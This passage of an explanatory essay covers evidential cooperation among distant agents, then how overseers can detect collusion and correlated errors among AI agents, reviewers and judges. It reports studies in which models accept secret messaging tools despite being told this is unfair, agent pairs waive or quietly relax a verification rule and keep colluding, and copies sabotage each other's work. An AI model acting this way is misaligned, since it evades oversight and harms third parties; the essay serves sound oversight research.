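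The Nash bargain has a weakness too, because some agents may do better by leaving others out. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each without cooperation. The Nash bargain gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. But players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Agents would then have to guess both the group and the terms that the others had in mind.

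Treutlein proves that any joint plan at least as good for every agent as no cooperation can be stable, given suitable beliefs about how the agents' choices are linked. Decision theory therefore doesn't determine which of these plans the agents will follow. Tacit collusion also leaves the choice of plan open.

### Is one choice enough evidence?

Distant strangers are not copies of an agent, so the agent's choice may be very weak evidence of what any one of them will do. Oesterheld replies that there may be enough of them to make up for this. If the agent's cooperating raises the probability it should assign to each of a billion others cooperating by one percentage point, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. If the billion choices are otherwise mostly independent, the total will almost certainly be close to what the agent expects, so this isn't a bet on a tiny chance of a huge prize.

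Some agents' decisions could be negatively correlated, so that one agent's cooperation would be a sign of another's defection. Oesterheld thinks this is rare. Most of us would raise our estimate of how many agents cooperate if we learned that a randomly chosen one had. Negative correlations also can't hold between every pair of agents. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

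A newer objection is harder to answer by appealing to the large number of agents. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Suppose there are a billion of each, and one agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that raises the probability of cooperation by 1 percentage point for those with different values and by 50 points for those with the same values. The agent's values then gain from 10 million extra cooperators but lose from the sacrifices of 500 million. Cooperation advances those values only if each act of help benefits them more than 50 times as much as each sacrifice sets them back. A larger universe would multiply both numbers equally, so this threshold would stay the same.

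Oesterheld's paper contains a partial reply: agents can reason in the same way about decisions while wanting very different things, and he names two writers who do. This makes it likely that there is some correlation between the decisions of agents with different values, but not that it is nearly as strong as the correlation among agents who share values. DiGiovanni's objection seems to require only a moderate difference between these correlations, which would remove most of the gains unless helping others takes very few resources.

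### Agents who have never considered the argument

Most agents have presumably never heard of superrationality, and many who know of it reject it. Oesterheld accepts that the argument for superrationality doesn't affect these agents' choices, so if you cooperate because of that argument, your choice is no evidence that they will cooperate too. Similarly, if you bandage your arm because it is bleeding, that gives you no reason to expect uninjured people to bandage theirs.

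He replies that the argument depends only on the agents who accept it. Even if 99.99% of agents ignore it, the remaining 0.01% of a vast population may still be numerous, and cooperators can aim their help at that minority's values. Free riders who share those values will also benefit, but this doesn't reduce what the cooperators receive from one another.

Treutlein's model supports this reply only if the minority is spread evenly across different values. Suppose half of the agents who share our values accept the argument, but only one in 20 of those with other values do. If the two populations are equally large, ten agents make the sacrifice for each one that reciprocates, so helping is worthwhile only if the recipient gains more than ten times what the helper gives up. Caring about distant places may make an agent more likely to take the argument seriously, so an uneven spread wouldn't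 be surprising.

### Doubts about evidential reasoning

A causal reasoner can accept every claim about distant agents and still refuse to cooperate, because its choice won't change what they do. The usual argument for this position is a case where acting on evidence looks foolish. In an example invented by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses, but only because a gene causes both the abscesses and a tendency to chew gum. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. Yet chewing is evidence of having the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to count against chewing.

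One reply is that evidential reasoners would chew the gum too. The gene presumably works by making people want gum. Someone who has read the study and decides by calculation already knows why they are inclined to chew or not, so their decision gives them no further evidence about the gene. In Reichenbach's terms, the known reasons for the decision screen it off from the gene. Similar reasoners can't dismiss the evidence about one another in this way, because they share the calculation itself.

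Another reply is to give up evidential decision theory but keep the cooperation. Several newer theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, distinguish a gene that influences a choice from a second agent working through the same reasoning. Under these theories, an agent should chew the gum and cooperate with its copies. It is much less clear than with copies that two humans, let alone two distant species, ever work through the same reasoning in the required sense.

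Treutlein also mentions a wager for people who are unsure whether evidential or causal reasoning is right. An agent's choice counts as millions of choices under evidential reasoning but only one under causal reasoning, so even a small probability that evidential reasoning is right might justify cooperating. The wager works only if we can compare the stakes under the two theories, and a committed causal reasoner has no obvious reason to accept that we can. DiGiovanni's objection also applies, because evidential reasoning by itself favours cooperating only if the gains from other agents' help exceed the losses from like-minded agents' sacrifices.

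### Distant agents and their values

No one can observe the agents the argument is about. Oesterheld argues for their existence from physical theories in which the universe is vast or infinite. An infinite universe would contain many similar agents, but total value would be hard to compare, since adding to an infinite amount may not make it larger. Treutlein's model avoids this problem by assuming a finite number of agents. He expects its conclusions to hold once the problem is solved, but is less confident that they hold in a universe where agents' values vary continuously instead of falling into a few distinct types.

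Estimating those values is even harder. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, meaning that a small omission could ruin an attempt to satisfy them. Someone who knew everything about human values except that people get bored might give us one excellent experience, repeated forever. If getting values slightly wrong makes help worthless, attempts to help distant strangers will usually fail.

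Oesterheld thinks that this overstates the danger and that cooperators have an easier task than satisfying one particular species, because they need only benefit *many* of the agents who cooperate. If evolved agents have similar values, help that doesn't suit one species will suit another, but if their values form small, isolated clusters, help based on a wrong guess may benefit nobody. He suggests looking for clues in how evolution and culture shape values, and leaving much of the work to better-informed descendants. Treutlein lists as an open question whether humans can make useful progress on this at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of the subject that evidential cooperation is not currently one of its research priorities.

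## What this means for monitoring AI agents

Someone who runs several AI agents on one network may need to check whether they are exchanging messages. Suppose a company has two agents that buy supplies for different offices. Each has to choose one of ten suppliers with the same prices and ratings. Over five rounds, each with a new list of suppliers, the two agents' choices match every time, and the log of messages between them is empty.

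An empty log shows only that the agents sent nothing through the channel it records. Whether their matching choices are suspicious depends on how often they would match without contact. If they chose at random, they would match five times in a row once in 100,000 attempts. In that case, an overseer who was 1% sure that the agents had a hidden channel that made them always match should be 99.9% sure after seeing five matches in a row. But copies of one model match much more often than they would by chance. If two copies match 60% of the time without contact, they match five times in a row in 7.8% of attempts, and the same overseer should be only about 11.5% sure.

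### Four explanations for one pattern

The buying agents may share a disposition, such as a habit of taking the first name on the list. Each may be reasoning about the other, perhaps because the company gets a discount if both offices use one supplier. One may be watching the effects of the other's orders, such as a falling stock count on a supplier's website, which is implicit communication. Or they may have an unseen channel, a way to exchange signals that the overseer doesn't record, such as a file that both can edit.

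These explanations predict different reactions to a change. Software agents are easier to test than people, because the overseer can save an agent's state and rerun it with one thing changed.

| What the overseer changes | What happens | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tells both agents that matching brings no benefit | They match as often as before | Shared disposition |
| Tells one agent that a person now does the other office's buying | Its choices change at once | Reasoning about the other agent |
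| Hides all orders until both agents have chosen | They match less often | Implicit communication |
| Keeps orders hidden and secretly assigns one agent a random supplier | The other agent chooses that supplier too | An unseen channel |

Aharon and colleagues could tell that most of their models' agreement came from habit because they compared ordinary instructions with instructions to coordinate. Hiding the listings board in Anthropic's pricing game would have shown whether the sellers needed to see one another's prices to match them. Assigning a random supplier is a form of the earlier replacement test. An agent with no information would choose the assigned supplier by luck one time in ten, but three times in a row only once in a thousand.

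The overseer can also give the suppliers meaningless new names and shuffle each agent's list separately. Matching then falls towards 10% if it came from a preference for familiar names or for the top of the list. Agents that reason about each other may start matching again by finding a new rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first name. Agents that can see each other's orders keep matching.

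More than one explanation can be true at once. Two agents with a strong shared habit might also have a communication channel that they use only for rare, important choices, and a few trials with office supplies would not reveal it.

Agents may well use such a channel if they have one. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered twelve models a secret way to message a partner during games with other players, and told them it was unfair to those players. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but when the offer didn't mention unfairness, they accepted 58% and 100% of the time, respectively. The experiment supplied the channel, so these figures don't show how often agents would find or build one themselves.

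### What statistics can detect

An overseer who can't rerun the agents has only a record of what they did. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used information theory to look for coordination in such records from groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing Group Binary Search. In this game, the agents choose numbers that must add up to a hidden number. They can't send messages, and their only feedback is "too high" or "too low".

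Riedl's tests check for synergy, which is information that several agents' actions carry together but not separately. Suppose a group's next total will be too high if exactly one of two agents just raised its number, and too low if both or neither did. If you know what only one agent did, the total is still equally likely to be too high or too low. Knowing both actions tells you which it will be, so together they carry one bit of information that neither carries alone.

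One of the tests computes

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

Here V is the group's error in one round, V′ is its error in the next, and Xₖ is agent k's contribution. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A positive S means that the group's error reveals more about the next error than the sum of what each agent's contribution reveals separately. S can be negative even when there is synergy, because the sum counts information shared by several agents' contributions more than once.

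Riedl checked whether a score could be due to chance by recalculating it on shuffled records. One shuffle swaps numbers among the agents within a round, which breaks up any lasting roles. Another shifts the records in time, which breaks the alignment between agents but keeps each agent's own pattern.

Across 600 groups, the combined evidence for synergy was very strong, but few groups stood out individually. S was significant at the 5% level in about 3.5% of groups, fewer than the 5% expected from a well-calibrated test if there were no synergy. A second test, which measures synergy between pairs of agents, was significant in about 32%. These tests can help a researcher studying hundreds of groups, but they would be a poor way for an overseer to detect synergy in a single group.

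A significant result also isn't evidence of hidden messages, since Riedl's agents had none. They were all reacting to the same feedback, and the wording of their prompts changed the statistics. Clear signs that three agents' actions together predicted the next error appeared only in groups whose prompts gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do. The success rate of these groups was no different from that of the others. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as a test of whether a group is more than the sum of its parts, which is a different question from whether its members communicate.

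Competition authorities face a similar problem with price screens, which are statistical tests for signs of collusion in market data, such as unusually steady prices. *A variance screen for collusion* (2006) found that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation more than tripled. The paper then searched for pockets of steady prices among petrol stations.

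Steady prices can have innocent causes. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, notes that a new technology or a firm's exit can make a competitive market look collusive. The OECD (2013) warns that screens can't distinguish explicit from tacit collusion and aren't sufficient proof of a cartel. According to *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (Pachnou and Westrik, 2022), authorities mostly use screens to decide what to investigate.

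Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and a screen flags 80% of those markets and 5% of the rest. It flags 16 markets with cartels and 49 without, so three-quarters of its alarms are false. A stricter screen would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cartels, a trade-off that Competition Policy International's *Developments in Cartel Screening* urges authorities to weigh openly. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several screens. If two equally good screens make independent errors, the markets flagged by both include about 13 of the cartels and two or three innocent markets. But a sudden change in costs might set off both screens in an innocent market.

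### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Similar errors are a problem for AI reviewers too, even if the reviewers never coordinate. Suppose two of them check the same code, and each misses 10% of the faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both are wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, both reviewers miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If the correlation is 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, they both miss 55 instead of 10. By the same formula, the two price screens would both flag about 26 innocent markets if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

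Measured correlations between language models are often high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

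Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure compares their actual agreement with what independent models would show:

(actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults agree on 82% of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 91%, which gives a score of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version of the score also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. They found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model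 right 67%.

Adding more judges doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By the standard formula, k judges with average error correlation ρ are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, so these nine are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" on ambiguous questions may be reasonable readings.

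Legal questions have clearer answers, but when several models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got one wrong, they still chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

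Even accurate correlations for every pair don't determine how often the whole group fails at once. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all faults, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent reviewers would. The share that all three miss could be as high as a quarter or as low as zero. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and tests it on 67 models, including several that were among the strongest in mid-2026. Every model was wrong on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics set, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

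An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses the error when both accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent. On three sets of questions, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the check was enough to prove a rate of only 2% to 11%.

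### Habits that outlast their cause

Agents can also develop a shared habit while working together. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that tested code and then accepted or rejected each other's findings. The rules let an agent accept only if it had received its partner's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents had only two rounds of 200-character messages, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, and accepting usually earned more than rejecting. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents accept anyway.

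All the pairs could talk, and they used their messages to exchange evidence. Agents explicitly agreed to waive the rule in 5 of the 15 Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs and 4 of the 15 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs. In the other pairs, including all 15 that ran GPT-6-Luna, the agents relaxed the rule without explicitly agreeing to.

Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two rounds, then resumed from it with one thing changed. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both accepted.

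| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, and the agents know** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Unexplained penalty for accepting** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **Penalty with an audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward stops, past messages deleted** | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| **Reward stops, all memory wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward continues, all memory wiped** | 12% | 79% | 16% |

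The agents' memories kept the habit going after the reward ended. Deleting one part of the memory often didn't stop it, and the habit formed again after a full wipe if the reward continued.

Replacing one agent had a similar result. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its verdicts. It did this without its old partner, so a continuing secret agreement can't explain its behaviour. With the reward still running, pairs with a newcomer from a different model returned to mutual acceptance within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Q-learning programs, by contrast, lose most of their coordination when they meet a new partner.

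Removing the cause worked better. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs fitted, then planted faulty work. The colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory accepted it in none. The agents had arguably been sensible to break a rule they could not follow, and they stopped relying on summaries once they could read the logs. Price-fixing would be harder to stop this way, because its cause is profit. Cahyono tried two market games, but neither gave a usable test because new agents had no competitive habit to return to. The study included only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, so its figures may overstate how persistent such habits usually are.

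### When matching does no harm

An overseer often has no reason to intervene when agents make matching choices. Two agents that add up the same column of figures correctly will get the same total. If the buying agents' favourite supplier can serve both offices at the usual price, it hardly matters why they both chose it. Matching matters more when somebody relies on the agents to differ, as with reviewers, or when it costs other people money, as with prices.

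It is sometimes hard to tell whether matching does harm. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that use language models to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but others may have lost every chance because the models made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that similar rankings can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

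### What the precautions cost

Using different models can reduce shared errors. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than one model of similar quality answering repeatedly. But Gorbett and colleagues found only a small and inconsistent benefit from pairing models of different families. With one method of reading the models' verdicts, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly.

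A less accurate model can cancel the benefit of using varied models. By the reviewers' formula, if two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of faults get past both. Replacing one with a reviewer from another model family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share of faults that get past both to 3.3%. But if the new reviewer misses 15% of faults instead of 10%, that share rises to 4.3%. Varied models are also worse at matching each other when a task requires it.

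Giving agents separate memories, or regularly wiping their memories, stops habits like those in Cahyono's experiment from building up, at least once the reward is gone. But the agents also lose useful experience and any prior agreement stored in memory. An overseer who wipes a memory should keep a copy, since it may be the only record of how a habit began.

Restricting what agents can see of one another's work limits both harmful and useful implicit communication. Robots that can't see which tunnels others have searched will search some of them twice. Visible traces can also help agents end a conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. They began sabotaging one another's work, but with the model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of these runs, agents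 had left explanations and apologies in shared files or in the notes attached to their code changes. Hiding such traces might have prevented both the sabotage and the truces.

When the agents work for sellers, delaying the traces may be better than hiding them, because high prices are harder to sustain when rivals are slow to learn of a price cut. But customers still need to see current prices, and a seller's agent could look them up by posing as a customer.
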